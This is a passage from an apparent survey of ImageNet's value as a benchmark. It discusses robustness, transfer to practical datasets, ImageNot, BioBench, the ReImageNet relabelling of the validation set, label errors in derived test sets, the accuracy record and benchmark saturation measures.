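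Radford and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on top of CLIP's image network, using ImageNet's training labels. This raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, about as much as the field had gained in the years after ResNet, but its average accuracy on the other test sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, whose makers had copied ImageNet's procedure, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. Part of the ImageNet gain probably came from learning which pictures and labels are typical of ImageNet.

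CLIP differed from earlier models in its training pictures, its use of captions and its training method, any of which might have made it more robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested these differences separately. In one experiment, models trained on ImageNet pictures with their original Flickr captions were no more robust than models trained on ImageNet's labels. The paper concluded that the variety of the training pictures was the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that the other differences contributed little or nothing. This fits the exception that Taori and colleagues had found.

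The original drops therefore occur mostly in models trained on ImageNet alone. In 2022, CoCa's score on ObjectNet was within four points of its ImageNet score. It scored higher on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, though both have only 200 classes, chosen to be easy to tell apart. On ImageNet-C, where ResNet-50 had an error score of 76.7, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) reported 28.2 for *DINOv2*, a model trained on 142 million images without labels or captions. Several of these test sets now leave little room to measure further progress, and they also contain label errors.

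### New tasks after further training

Most people who use a pretrained network want it for their own pictures, not for ImageNet's classes, so they want to know whether a higher ImageNet score makes a network a better starting point.

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2019) tested whether networks that are more accurate on ImageNet are also more accurate on other datasets. They compared 16 networks on 12 datasets, which included pictures of food, pets, flowers, cars, aircraft and textures. In one experiment they left each network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. In another they trained the whole network further on the new dataset, which is known as fine-tuning. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new datasets was 0.99 in the first experiment and 0.96 in the second, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line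 relation. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what researchers can conclude from benchmark scores, describes the models' order as almost perfectly preserved.

The study also found that several common training tricks raised a network's ImageNet score slightly but made its output much less useful to the simple classifier. On the datasets of cars and aircraft, networks that started from ImageNet did barely better than networks trained from scratch. The design of the network carried over to these datasets, but the visual features learned from ImageNet added little.

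Four years later, Kornblith and two co-authors reported a much less encouraging result in *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023). They tested networks on six datasets that people had collected to solve practical problems: identifying animals in camera-trap pictures, grading diabetic eye disease, detecting skin cancer, recognising diseases of cassava leaves, classifying land use from satellite pictures, and locating proteins in cells under a microscope. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57%, AlexNet's level, to 83%. On several of the six datasets, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not reliably perform better. On some, randomly distorting the training pictures improved results even when using a network with higher ImageNet accuracy did not.

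The choice of datasets explains most of the disagreement. Researchers had made most of the twelve earlier datasets to compare models, usually from photographs on the web. Like ImageNet's images, these are pictures that somebody chose to take and share, with the object in plain view. Some of the classes also overlap with ImageNet's, since one of the twelve datasets consists of cats and dogs. A camera trap, by contrast, may photograph only half an animal, at night. A photograph of a retina has no separate objects, and the signs of disease may be a few pixels wide.

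The correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 are for performance averaged over twelve datasets, which smooths out peculiarities that matter to someone with a single task. On a practical task, the limit on the score may also be something a better network cannot do much about, such as disagreement between doctors about the labels or too few examples of a rare disease.

So both findings can be true. ImageNet progress up to about 2018 was useful well beyond ImageNet's own classes, but mostly for pictures that resembled ImageNet's. It is weak evidence of progress in medicine or ecology, as Miller and colleagues' tests on tissue slides also suggest.

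### ImageNot

All these studies used networks that had been trained on ImageNet or tested on familiar kinds of pictures. They leave open whether the network designs are good in general or merely suit ImageNet, on which researchers had refined them for a decade. To test this, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could make it.

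ImageNot has 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each, taken from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion captioned web pictures. Salaudeen and Hardt started with the nouns in WordNet, removed everything that belonged to an ImageNet class, and kept the nouns with enough suitable captions, which left classes such as "cleats" and "batter". They then used RoBERTa, a text-only language model, to find the captions closest in meaning to each class's definition, and added the pictures with those captions to the dataset. Nobody checked whether the pictures matched their classes, so many labels are wrong.

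A network could tell ImageNot pictures from ImageNet pictures 97% of the time, so the two datasets are very different by Torralba and Efros's test.

Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known designs from scratch on ImageNot. From best to worst on ImageNet, these were EfficientNet V2, ConvNeXt, a vision transformer, ResNet-152, Inception V3, DenseNet, MobileNet V3, VGG-19 and AlexNet. Because they knew this order, they could have kept adjusting a model until it had the same rank on ImageNot. To prevent this, they fixed in advance which settings they could change and how many attempts each model would get.

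The nine models finished in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet, and their relative gains over AlexNet matched. A model with 1.3 times AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet had about 1.3 times its accuracy on ImageNot. The ratios on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99, and a line fitted to them had a slope of 1.01. Absolute accuracy was much lower on ImageNot. AlexNet fell from 57% to about 40%, and EfficientNet V2 fell from 85% to about 60%.

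Wrong labels could explain why both models kept about 70% of their ImageNet score. If 30% of the test labels were wrong in ways no model could predict, every model would lose about 30% of its score, and neither the order nor the ratios would change. The real causes are more mixed, because ImageNot's pictures are also more varied and the models had to learn from the same bad labels. But anything that lowers every model's score by a similar proportion would leave the ranking unchanged.

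Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that there may be nothing special about ImageNet as a benchmark except its size and variety, and that a benchmark may not need clean labels to measure progress. This is convincing for comparing AlexNet with ResNet, but not for comparing models half a point apart in accuracy. Bad labels shrink such a gap to about a third of a point, and results from nine designs spread over 28 points can't show whether the ranking would hold for gaps that small.

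The choice of designs may also have helped. Salaudeen and Hardt picked ones available in the main software libraries, which they took as a sign of influence. A design that worked only on ImageNet would probably not have become popular enough to be included. Each design also came with its own training recipe. AlexNet's allowed 90 passes through the data, while ConvNeXt's allowed up to 600 and mixed and distorted the training pictures much more heavily. The experiment therefore shows that designs and recipes together keep their order, but not how much each contributes.

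ImageNet was better than ImageNot for pretraining. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the networks further on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the pretraining dataset correlated with accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.95 for ImageNet and 0.83 for ImageNot. When they retrained only the last layer, the networks pretrained on ImageNet were clearly more accurate. Careful labels seem to matter more for what a network learns than for how it ranks against other networks.

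### Predicting the quality of current models

The nine ImageNot models were all trained on the same images, so they differed only in design and training recipe. But people choosing a vision model today are usually comparing models trained on different images, and CLIP had already shown that two such models can tie on ImageNet and score 40 points apart on ObjectNet.

*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) measured how well ImageNet scores predict the performance of recent models on ecological tasks. Its nine datasets contain 3.1 million images. The tasks include identifying plants from pressed specimens, telling individual beluga whales apart and recognising what zebras and giraffes are doing in drone videos. For each task, Stevens trained a simple classifier on the output of each of 46 pretrained models from 11 families, leaving the models themselves unchanged. Most of the scores give rare species the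 same weight as common ones.

ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in BioBench scores. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when they rank the models identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated, was 0.55 for all the models and 0.42 for those above 75% on ImageNet. On three tasks that Stevens examined separately, the correlation fell below 0.25 among the strongest models.

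| Model | ImageNet | BioBench average |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 88.9% | 43.5 |
| SigLIP | 87.8% | 42.0 |
| DINOv2 | 86.7% | 41.7 |
| AIMv2 | 86.7% | 36.9 |
| CLIP | 83.9% | 36.7 |
| BioCLIP 2 | 80.0% | 41.7 |
| BioCLIP | 58.5% | 34.3 |

The two BioCLIP models learned from pictures of living things. BioCLIP 2 is almost seven points behind AIMv2 on ImageNet but five points ahead on BioBench. The original BioCLIP is 25 points behind CLIP on ImageNet but only two behind on BioBench. In these comparisons, the training pictures made more difference to BioBench scores than whatever ImageNet measures. ImageNet was still somewhat useful, since the model with the highest ImageNet score in the table also had the highest BioBench score.

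Stevens estimates that when two models both score above 75% on ImageNet, the one with the higher ImageNet score does worse on BioBench about 30% of the time. The true figure is probably a little higher, because Stevens calculated it by putting Spearman's rank correlation into the formula (1 − correlation) / 2. That formula is correct for Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs the two benchmarks rank in opposite orders, and Spearman's is usually larger. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a Spearman correlation of 0.42 means that about 36% of pairs are ranked in opposite orders.

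It is less certain that ImageNet has become a worse guide as models have improved. Correlations tend to shrink when the models compared have similar scores, just as height predicts less about basketball success among professional players than among people in general. The 95% range for the stronger models, 0.15 to 0.65, includes the correlation for all 46 models. One passage of the paper also gives different figures for this comparison, 0.82 and 0.55.

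Some of the disagreement comes from BioBench's own limits. On the plankton task, the best version of each model family scored between 2.1 and 4.2, and guessing scores 2.1, so the task can hardly rank the models. Most models did almost as badly at identifying belugas, although a specialised system reaches 66.5. Stevens acknowledges that testing the models without further training understates what they could achieve with it. The study also covers only ecology, and models may rank differently on images of factory parts or X-rays.

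Stevens advises anyone choosing a model for such pictures to test the candidates on the task itself. This used to take much more work than looking up an ImageNet score, because every ecology dataset had its own file format and scoring program. Now that the datasets are in one package, running a large model on all nine tasks takes at most six hours on a single GPU.

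## Relabelling the whole validation set, 2024 to 2026

By 2024 several groups had published corrected labels for ImageNet's validation images, and Kisel and colleagues found that the corrections often contradicted one another. Of the validation images, 57.2% had been reviewed by at least two studies, and the studies agreed on the labels for only 58% of those, or 33% of the whole set. Where they agreed, the original label was right about 94% of the time.

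The studies disagreed partly because they had asked their workers different questions, and because Kisel and colleagues accepted the Mechanical Turk verdicts from one study only when all five workers agreed. But every study had kept ImageNet's list of classes, some of which are so poorly defined that careful people will label the same picture differently.

### Classes whose names do not fit their pictures

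WordNet defines a "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat. ImageNet's pictures for the class include striped house cats, small American wild cats and many tigers, although tigers have their own class. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an openly available model of the same type as CLIP, on the class's training pictures. It classified 57% of them as tabby cats (another ImageNet class), 24% as tigers and only 7% as tiger cats.

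They also hired a wildlife expert to check the validation pictures for four classes in the weasel family. The expert accepted 68% of the labels for "mink", 44% for "weasel" and 32% for "polecat". Only one of the 50 pictures labelled "black-footed ferret" shows that animal, and 40 show domestic ferrets, which have no ImageNet class. More votes from ordinary workers would not have helped, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

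In some classes, the training and validation pictures differ. The training pictures for "canoe" mostly show canoes, with some kayaks and other boats, but all 50 validation pictures show kayaks. OpenCLIP got 48% of these right when the class was called "canoe" and 100% when Kisel and colleagues renamed it "kayak". In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation pictures show the same building in Buenos Aires.

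Class names affect the accuracy of any model that chooses between classes by name. ImageNet's "sorrel" is a reddish-brown horse, but the word more often means a plant. OpenCLIP recognised none of the sorrels under ImageNet's name and 98% of them under "common sorrel horse". A network trained on ImageNet's labels never has this problem, because it is trained to match pictures to class numbers, not names.

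Kisel and colleagues also rescored EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, without the duplicated validation images, and its score rose from 85.6% to 86.6%. Other repairs, such as replacing the kayaks with canoes, would be more disruptive because new scores would no longer be comparable with more than a decade of old ones.

### Seven annotators and a changing rulebook

The group next relabelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch as part of *Aiming for Perfect ImageNet-1K*, a project of the Visual Recognition Group at the Czech Technical University in Prague. Volkov and colleagues described the result, ReImageNet, in August 2026.

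The researchers recruited and trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, instead of using an online marketplace. None was a professional expert on the classes, though some knew a lot about dogs, cars or rocks. The annotators studied the known problem classes and practised on difficult ones until their work met a set standard. Later the researchers sometimes gave several annotators the same images without telling them, to check whether their labels were consistent.

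The researchers divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, with a median of seven classes per group. The largest group contained the 59 bird classes. Before labelling a group, an annotator looked through its pictures and used them to write a working definition of each class. WordNet defines the class "ear", for example, as ears of grain in general, but nearly all its pictures show maize. In such cases the team preferred to change the definition and keep the pictures.

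The annotators then drew a box around each object and gave it one or more labels. Next to the image, they saw five boxes proposed by a detection program and OpenCLIP's 20 most likely classes, with example pictures. They could ignore these suggestions. They also marked toys, drawings, reflections, objects identifiable only from text in the picture, groups of five or more objects of one class, and objects that stood out immediately.

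Volkov and colleagues expected to write the rules in advance, since they had already studied the dataset's problems, but new cases kept forcing them to revise the rules. At first, annotators had to label every visible object. In a photograph of a hot-air balloon, annotators found minivans a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only by zooming in. The labels then depended on how hard each person looked, so the team limited the task to objects that people notice when they first see the image.

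Kisel's 2026 study of multimodal language models tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on an early version of the new labels, which covered 625 classes, and this led to a second round of checking. Annotators looked again at images where they had rejected ImageNet's label and GPT-4o disagreed with their correction. They saw the competing labels in random order, without knowing their sources. Among images they had given a single label, they judged their first correction completely wrong in 50.6% of cases. These were the most disputed images, so the error rate for the whole set must be far lower, but the result showed that trained people with good tools still make many mistakes on difficult pictures.

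In the second round, annotators therefore review the images again with finished rules and suggestions from language models. This round was still under way when the paper appeared. The share of images with no valid class had already fallen from 4.7% in an earlier description of the dataset, *ReImageNet*, to 3.8% in the paper.

### One label in eight is wrong

| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
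|---|---|---|
| One class, the same as the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One class, different from the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several classes, without the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The original label is wrong in the second, fourth and fifth rows, which add up to 6,036 images, or 12.1%. Guo gets 11.1% from the same annotations after excluding the 2% of images the annotators were unsure about.

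The new labels assign several classes to 33.3% of the images, compared with between 11.0% and 21.6% in earlier relabelling studies. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to their original instruction to label everything. Their annotators also had more chances to find a second object than ReaL's raters, who checked only half of the validation set. Some of the additional labels describe the same object. Every agaric is a mushroom, and both are ImageNet classes, so the researchers automatically added "mushroom" to every image labelled "agaric".

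The share of images with more than one valid label depends on how people look for them. Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, had annotators choose from 20 suggested classes for every picture in ImageNetV2. They found two or more valid labels for 47.9% of the pictures, whereas an earlier study had estimated 34.4% from a sample, so it is hard to call any one percentage correct. The share of wrong labels depends less on the method, because annotators only have to check whether the named object is there.

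### Turning text answers into classes

A multimodal language model answers in text, so evaluators have to match its answer to a class. Kisel's study compared three ways of doing this and found that the choice can change a model's score by more than ten points.

The easiest test is multiple choice. GPT-4o picked ImageNet's label 99.6% of the time when the three wrong options were random classes, and 90.7% of the time when they were classes that another model often confuses with the right one. With all 1,000 classes as options, it scored about 75% on the same images. Multiple-choice results are therefore a poor basis for comparing a language model with an ordinary classifier.

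Another problem is that a model given the full list sometimes answers with something that is not on it. GPT-4o did so for 5.3% of the images, and LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, for 26.8%. Earlier researchers had counted all such answers as wrong. The new study used a text encoder, a network that turns words into lists of numbers, to replace each one with the class whose name had the most similar numbers. This raised LLaVA-OneVision's score from 43.4% to 52.7% and GPT-4o's from 75.4% to 76.4%.

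The third method leaves out the list and has the model describe the main object as specifically as it can, for example as a "golden retriever puppy". The text encoder then finds the closest class. Earlier work only checked whether a class name appeared in the answer, and concluded that language models do badly without a list. With the encoder, two of the four models that could be tested both ways did better without the list than with it.

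Volkov and colleagues used this third method for all their language models, so the scores depend partly on the matching. In the earlier study, Qwen3-VL, an open Chinese model, scored between 57.7% and 68.7% depending on the encoder and on whether the class names were first put into short sentences. GPT-4o scored 5.5 points higher with the list than without it, so the scores below may understate what GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, can do.

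### Who gains from the corrections

The table leaves out images with no valid class. Scores under the new labels are multi-label accuracy. The last column combines the paper's results for the 4,150 remaining images whose original label the annotators rejected.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Gain in points | New-label accuracy where the original label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | 5.10 | 44.1% |
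| Qwen3-VL | 70.95% | 77.04% | 6.09 | 45.2% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.74% | 88.99% | 2.25 | 40.1% |
| DINOv3 | 86.49% | 87.69% | 1.20 | 33.9% |
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | 0.05 | 33.6% |

EVA-02, a vision transformer further trained on ImageNet's labels, was the most accurate ImageNet model on a widely used public list. It has learned the patterns in those labels, including the mistakes, so correcting a label lowers its score about as often as it raises it. A language model that describes the picture in ordinary words is less likely to have matched the mistaken labels, so it loses fewer points when they are corrected.

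Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. GPT-5.4 disagreed with the original label on 27% of the images and EVA-02 on only 9%, so GPT-5.4 had about three times as many errors that relabelling could turn into correct answers. But this cannot explain why SigLIP2-g gained almost twice as much as DINOv3 from nearly the same starting score. SigLIP2-g matches pictures with class names, as CLIP does. DINOv3 learned from pictures without labels, but to classify a picture with it, Volkov and colleagues found the 11 most similar ImageNet training pictures and used their labels. DINOv3's predictions therefore reflected ImageNet's labelling habits, while SigLIP2-g's mostly did not.

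The annotators had seen suggestions from OpenCLIP and, in the second round, from language models, which may have biased the new labels in favour of such models. In Kisel's study, however, GPT-4o already did better than EVA-02 before the annotators saw any language model's suggestions. On images with one object and a wrong original label, GPT-4o was right 38% of the time and EVA-02 27%.

Even with the new labels, EVA-02 leads GPT-5.4 by almost 14 points. The language models do comparatively well when an object has to be recognised from text. On the 284 single-class images of this kind, GPT-5.4 was 87% accurate and Qwen3-VL was 92% accurate, both far above their averages.

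EVA-02's lead over SigLIP2-g is less secure. Volkov and colleagues used the boxes to cut out 38,628 image regions, each containing exactly one labelled object and as much of its surroundings as possible. On these, SigLIP2-g scored 78.9% and EVA-02 77.8%. On tight crops of all 96,051 boxes, SigLIP2-g scored 71.4% and EVA-02 58.0%. Tight crops are a harsh test of EVA-02 because they are unlike anything in its ImageNet training, but the results suggest that it relies heavily on seeing the whole scene.

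### The highest honest score

The counts in the paper make it possible to work out a ceiling for ordinary ImageNet scores. Consider a model that always names something that is really in the picture. It can match the original label only where that label is valid. Among the images with at least one valid class, that is

(28,685 + 15,279) / 48,114 = 43,964 / 48,114 = 91.4%

EVA-02's score on the original labels is 91.33%, almost exactly the same. It did not get there by being right on nearly every one of those 43,964 images, as a further calculation from the same table shows:

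1. A score of 91.33% means that EVA-02 matched the original label on about 43,943 images.
2. Where the original label is valid, EVA-02 gave a valid answer on 96.91% of the 28,685 images with one class and 96.68% of the 15,279 with several. That is about 42,570 images, and it cannot have matched a valid original label on more than these.
3. The other matches, about 1,370, must come from the 4,150 images whose original label the annotators rejected.

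So EVA-02 reproduced a rejected label on at least a third of those 4,150 images. The true share is probably higher, because some of its valid answers on pictures with several objects must have named a different object from ImageNet's label. Volkov and colleagues do not report the one-third figure, but it follows from their table.

Their scoring treats inseparable pairs of classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook", as the same class, so some of the 1,370 answers may be the other class in the pair rather than the rejected label itself. The 91.4% ceiling also depends on this rule and is lower under ordinary scoring.

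Including the 1,886 images with no valid class lowers the ceiling to 43,964 out of 50,000, or 87.9%. EVA-02 scores well above this on the full set, at 90.73%. The difference between its two scores implies that it gave ImageNet's label on about three quarters of the images in which the annotators found no ImageNet class. GPT-5.4 did so on about 40%. Some of these matches are harmless, since a model that must choose from a list will pick the closest class, as ImageNet's makers did, but none of them is evidence of correct recognition.

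Even 91.4% is a generous ceiling, because it assumes that the model always correctly guesses which of several objects ImageNet labelled. The unbiased oracle, which picks one of the valid labels at random, would score about 72% on the same images. This estimate assumes that pictures with a valid original label have as many labels as other pictures with several classes. A model that named the most prominent object would do better than the oracle, but nobody knows by how much.

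All these figures assume that the annotators were right, but many of their individual verdicts are open to dispute. Guo found that ReImageNet and ReaL agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images. They disagree on about 7,000 images, which is more than the total number of labels that ReImageNet rejects. So in some of the 1,370 cases, EVA-02 and ImageNet may be right and the annotators wrong. For example, an easily missed object may have no box even though ImageNet's label for it is accurate. The ceiling is better supported, because ReaL used a different procedure and put the accuracy of the original labels at 90.0%.

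### Errors in the test sets built from ImageNet

ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and similar test sets have new pictures but use ImageNet's classes, so they can have the same faults. Relabelling them all would take years. Volkov and colleagues instead estimated the number of errors from the answers of GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, which tend to make different mistakes.

They first took the ImageNet images on which the two models gave the same answer. By the new labels, that shared answer was wrong 4.74% of the time. On ImageNetV2 the models agreed on 6,801 pictures, and their answer differed from the picture's label 11.15% of the time. If the models are as reliable on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, they account for 4.74 points of this, and the remaining 6.41 points are errors in the labels:

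(11.15% − 4.74%) × 6,801 ≈ 436 pictures

For test sets with fewer classes, the researchers used only the matching ImageNet classes for the comparison.

| Test set | Pictures | Shared answer wrong on ImageNet | Shared answer differs from label on test set | Estimated label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 4.74% | 11.15% | 436 (4.4%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 2.57% | 14.80% | 433 (5.8%) |
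| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 2.97% | 4.99% | 456 (1.5%) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 4.74% | 13.38% | 2,861 (5.6%) |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 5.30% | 8.96% | 436 (2.3%) |

Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because the method finds no errors among the pictures on which the models disagree. The figures are lower bounds only if the models are equally reliable on both sets, which is doubtful for drawings and for ImageNet-A, whose makers chose pictures that fool classifiers. Also, the shared answer on ImageNet counts as right if it names any object in the picture, whereas a set like ImageNetV2 has one label per picture. Some of the 436 "errors" in ImageNetV2 may therefore be correct labels for pictures in which the models named another object.

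Guo checked ImageNet-A directly by having one person label 200 of its images without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 images that this person could decide, 10% had a wrong label, with a 95% range of 5% to 16%. This is consistent with the lower bound of 5.8%, but no higher than the error rate of ImageNet. Two newer language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, had flagged only 4% of a larger sample, and together they caught one of the errors that the person found. Estimates that rely on models alone can therefore be far off.

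A test set built from images that models get wrong risks collecting mislabelled images, because a model also "fails" when the label is wrong. In ImageNet's validation set, Guo found that 28% of the images a single ResNet-50 misclassifies have a wrong label. The share rises to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 of the classifiers he tested get wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 images show a single, correctly labelled object, which is the kind of image a hard test set is meant to contain.

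ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures from ImageNet and similar datasets that CLIP could not classify in any of 324 zoomed views. About half come from ImageNet's validation set. Guo looked these up in ReImageNet and found that for 32% of them, none of the answers ImageNet-Hard accepts is correct. ImageNet-A probably avoided this problem because its makers picked clear pictures by hand after the automatic filter.

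### What the new labels leave open

Volkov and colleagues list several weaknesses in their own work. All the annotators are European and may misjudge objects from elsewhere, such as the abaya, a robe worn in parts of the Muslim world. For wild animals they relied on websites, and even experts find many of the species hard to tell apart. A mistake in a shared class definition affects every picture of that class. People also differ in what they notice first. Finally, the photographs are from 2012 or earlier, and the objects in some classes look different today.

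The training set still has its old labels. The new definitions describe the validation images and may not suit the training images, as with the canoes. *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature* (Chen, Harun and Kanan, 2026) used an automatic method to give the training images several labels each, because over a million images are too many for a small team to check by hand.

Volkov and colleagues have published ReImageNet's labels and definitions and invite outside corrections. They argue that nobody should expect to label a dataset of this size properly in one pass. Corrections improve the labels over time, but ReImageNet scores are only comparable if they use the same version.

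## Whether ImageNet can still tell the best models apart

Researchers still compete on the 2012 labels, and the record has risen slowly since 2021. The remaining gaps between models are small and may no longer separate better models from worse ones.

### The record from 2017 to 2026

The table starts with PNASNet, the most accurate network that Recht and colleagues tested, and shows the main advances since then. Most of the scores come from an archived leaderboard, OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*. It lacks several records, so the ViT-G/14 score comes from Codesota's *ImageNet-1K* and the CoAtNet-7 score from Wizwand, both websites that track results. The last two scores are from *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) and *OmniVec* (2023).

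| Date | Model | Top-1 accuracy | Outside training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | PNASNet | 82.9% | none |
| June 2019 | FixRes | 86.4% | about a billion Instagram pictures |
| November 2019 | Noisy Student | 88.4% | 300 million unlabelled pictures |
| Early 2021 | Meta Pseudo Labels | 90.2% | 300 million unlabelled pictures |
| June 2021 | ViT-G/14 | 90.45% | about 3 billion labelled pictures |
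| June 2021 | CoAtNet-7 | 90.88% | about 3 billion labelled pictures |
| March 2022 | Model soups (BASIC-L) | 90.98% | billions of labelled and captioned pictures |
| May 2022 | CoCa | 91.0% | billions of labelled and captioned pictures |
| February 2023 | BASIC-L, trained with Lion | 91.1% | billions of labelled and captioned pictures |
| November 2023 | OmniVec | 92.4% | other pictures, video, sound, text and 3D scans |

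The record accuracy on ImageNet rose by 7.3 points in the three years to early 2021 and by only 0.9 points in the next two. The leaderboard dates Meta Pseudo Labels to March 2020, when the paper first appeared, but its 90.2% accuracy was reported in a later version.

OmniVec's score of 92.4% does not fit the pattern. OmniVec, a single network that learns from several kinds of data, beat the previous record by 1.3 points, more than the field had gained since early 2021. Before its final training on ImageNet it scored 88.6%, while an ordinary vision transformer of similar size scored 89.1%. Its successor, OmniVec2, appears on the archived leaderboard with only 89.3%. The OmniVec paper also reports the model's accuracy on Places-365, a set of scene images, as 63.5% in a table but 61.6% in the text. If the 92.4% is right, OmniVec matched ImageNet's label on 46,200 images. The annotators who relabelled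 the validation set accepted that label for only 43,964, so at least 2,200 of the matches would be with labels they rejected.

No later model in these lists has scored higher. The best later result on the archived leaderboard is 89.5%, from Apple's AIMv2 in November 2024. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) still claim a state-of-the-art ImageNet result of 89.3%, for a model trained on more than 15 billion captioned pictures from Facebook and Instagram.

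A score of 89.3% can count as a record because many researchers now test models differently. Most of the older records came from fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet, while newer papers often leave it frozen and train only a simple classifier on its output. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared leading models in this newer way and also reported 89.3% for Meta's Perception Encoder. It reported 87.9% for the largest AIMv2, 1.6 points less than AIMv2's developers had, probably because the DINOv3 team used a simpler classifier. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between the leading models.

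Siméoni and colleagues describe an "accuracy plateau" on ImageNet. By May 2026, Codesota's *Image Classification* had marked the benchmark as saturated, and CoCa was still in first place. Wizwand lists the same 50,000 images under two names and shows CoAtNet-7 as the record holder under one and a model soup under the other.

### How much comes from outside data

Every record in the table after 2017 used outside data, so the table doesn't show how much of the progress came from better methods. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, therefore separately tracked results with and without extra training data.

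The archived leaderboard has one fairly clean comparison of training data, in which the network and image resolution stayed the same. MaxViT-B, a medium-sized network, scored 86.7% when trained only on the benchmark's own pictures, 88.38% with the full ImageNet collection added, and 88.82% with JFT, Google's private collection of labelled pictures. The extra pictures raised the score by up to 2.1 points, more than twice the rise in the record from early 2021 to February 2023.

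Methods improved too. In November 2021, MAE and PeCo, two networks trained only on ImageNet's pictures, reached 87.8% and 88.3%. Both first learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures and then trained on the labels. They scored about five points higher than PNASNet, which had trained on the same 1.28 million pictures four years earlier. The leaderboard shows little progress without outside data since then, so this record has also levelled off, roughly two and a half points below the record with outside data.

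### Saturation and stagnation

The top scores on a benchmark can stop rising because the benchmark is worn out, or because it is hard and progress has to wait for a better method. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and it may become useful again when better models arrive. The definition leaves out human performance because models can surpass people and still differ measurably from one another.

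To measure saturation, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. On a test with n items,

SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, and R is the gap divided by SE. S is 1 when the gap is zero and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7, very high when it is at least 0.9, and very low when it is below 0.01.

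The exponent α controls how much the number of test items affects the result. At α = 1 the formula is the usual one for sampling error, and at α = 0 the number of items has no effect. Akhtar and colleagues use α = 0.5.

Suppose the best model scores 91% on ImageNet and the fifth best 90%. At α = 0.5, the effective number of images is √50,000, or about 224. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is then 2.8 points, so R, the gap divided by its standard error, is 0.36. S is 0.88, which means high saturation. At α = 1, the effective number of images is the full 50,000, the standard error is 0.19 points, R is 5.4 and S is practically zero.

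The same calculation for real scores gives:

| Models compared | First | Fifth | S at α = 0.5 | S at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived leaderboard | 91.0% | 90.2% | 0.92 | about 0 |
| The same, with the missing BASIC-L and CoAtNet-7 | 91.1% | 90.88% | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| The same, with OmniVec as well | 92.4% | 90.94% | 0.73 | about 0 |
| Frozen models tested by Siméoni and colleagues | 89.3% | 87.9% | 0.80 | about 0 |

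The last row leaves out the older models that Siméoni and colleagues listed from another paper with a slightly different procedure.

### Why the verdict depends on α

At α = 0.5, the index treats ImageNet's 50,000 photographs as if there were only 224, so a one-point lead amounts to about two pictures. Akhtar and colleagues made this adjustment because their benchmarks range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand items, and with the raw numbers the largest would have come out as barely saturated almost regardless of their scores. The adjustment is a sensible compromise for comparing many benchmarks, but it doesn't estimate how much a particular test can measure.

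When they changed α from 0.5 to 1, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. Most moved to a neighbouring one, but ImageNet usually moves from one end of the scale to the other because its test set is so large.

For a single benchmark, α = 1 is the better guide to sampling error, but it is still too cautious because it ignores that all the models were tested on the same images. In the table's second row, the first and fifth models differ by 0.22 points, or 110 images, which is not significant by the ordinary formula. By Yadav and Bottou's test, the difference would be significant if there were at most about 4,200 images that only one of the two models classified correctly. Each model makes about 4,500 errors, so they would have to share at least 2,400 of them. They probably do, since many of the errors come from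 faulty labels.

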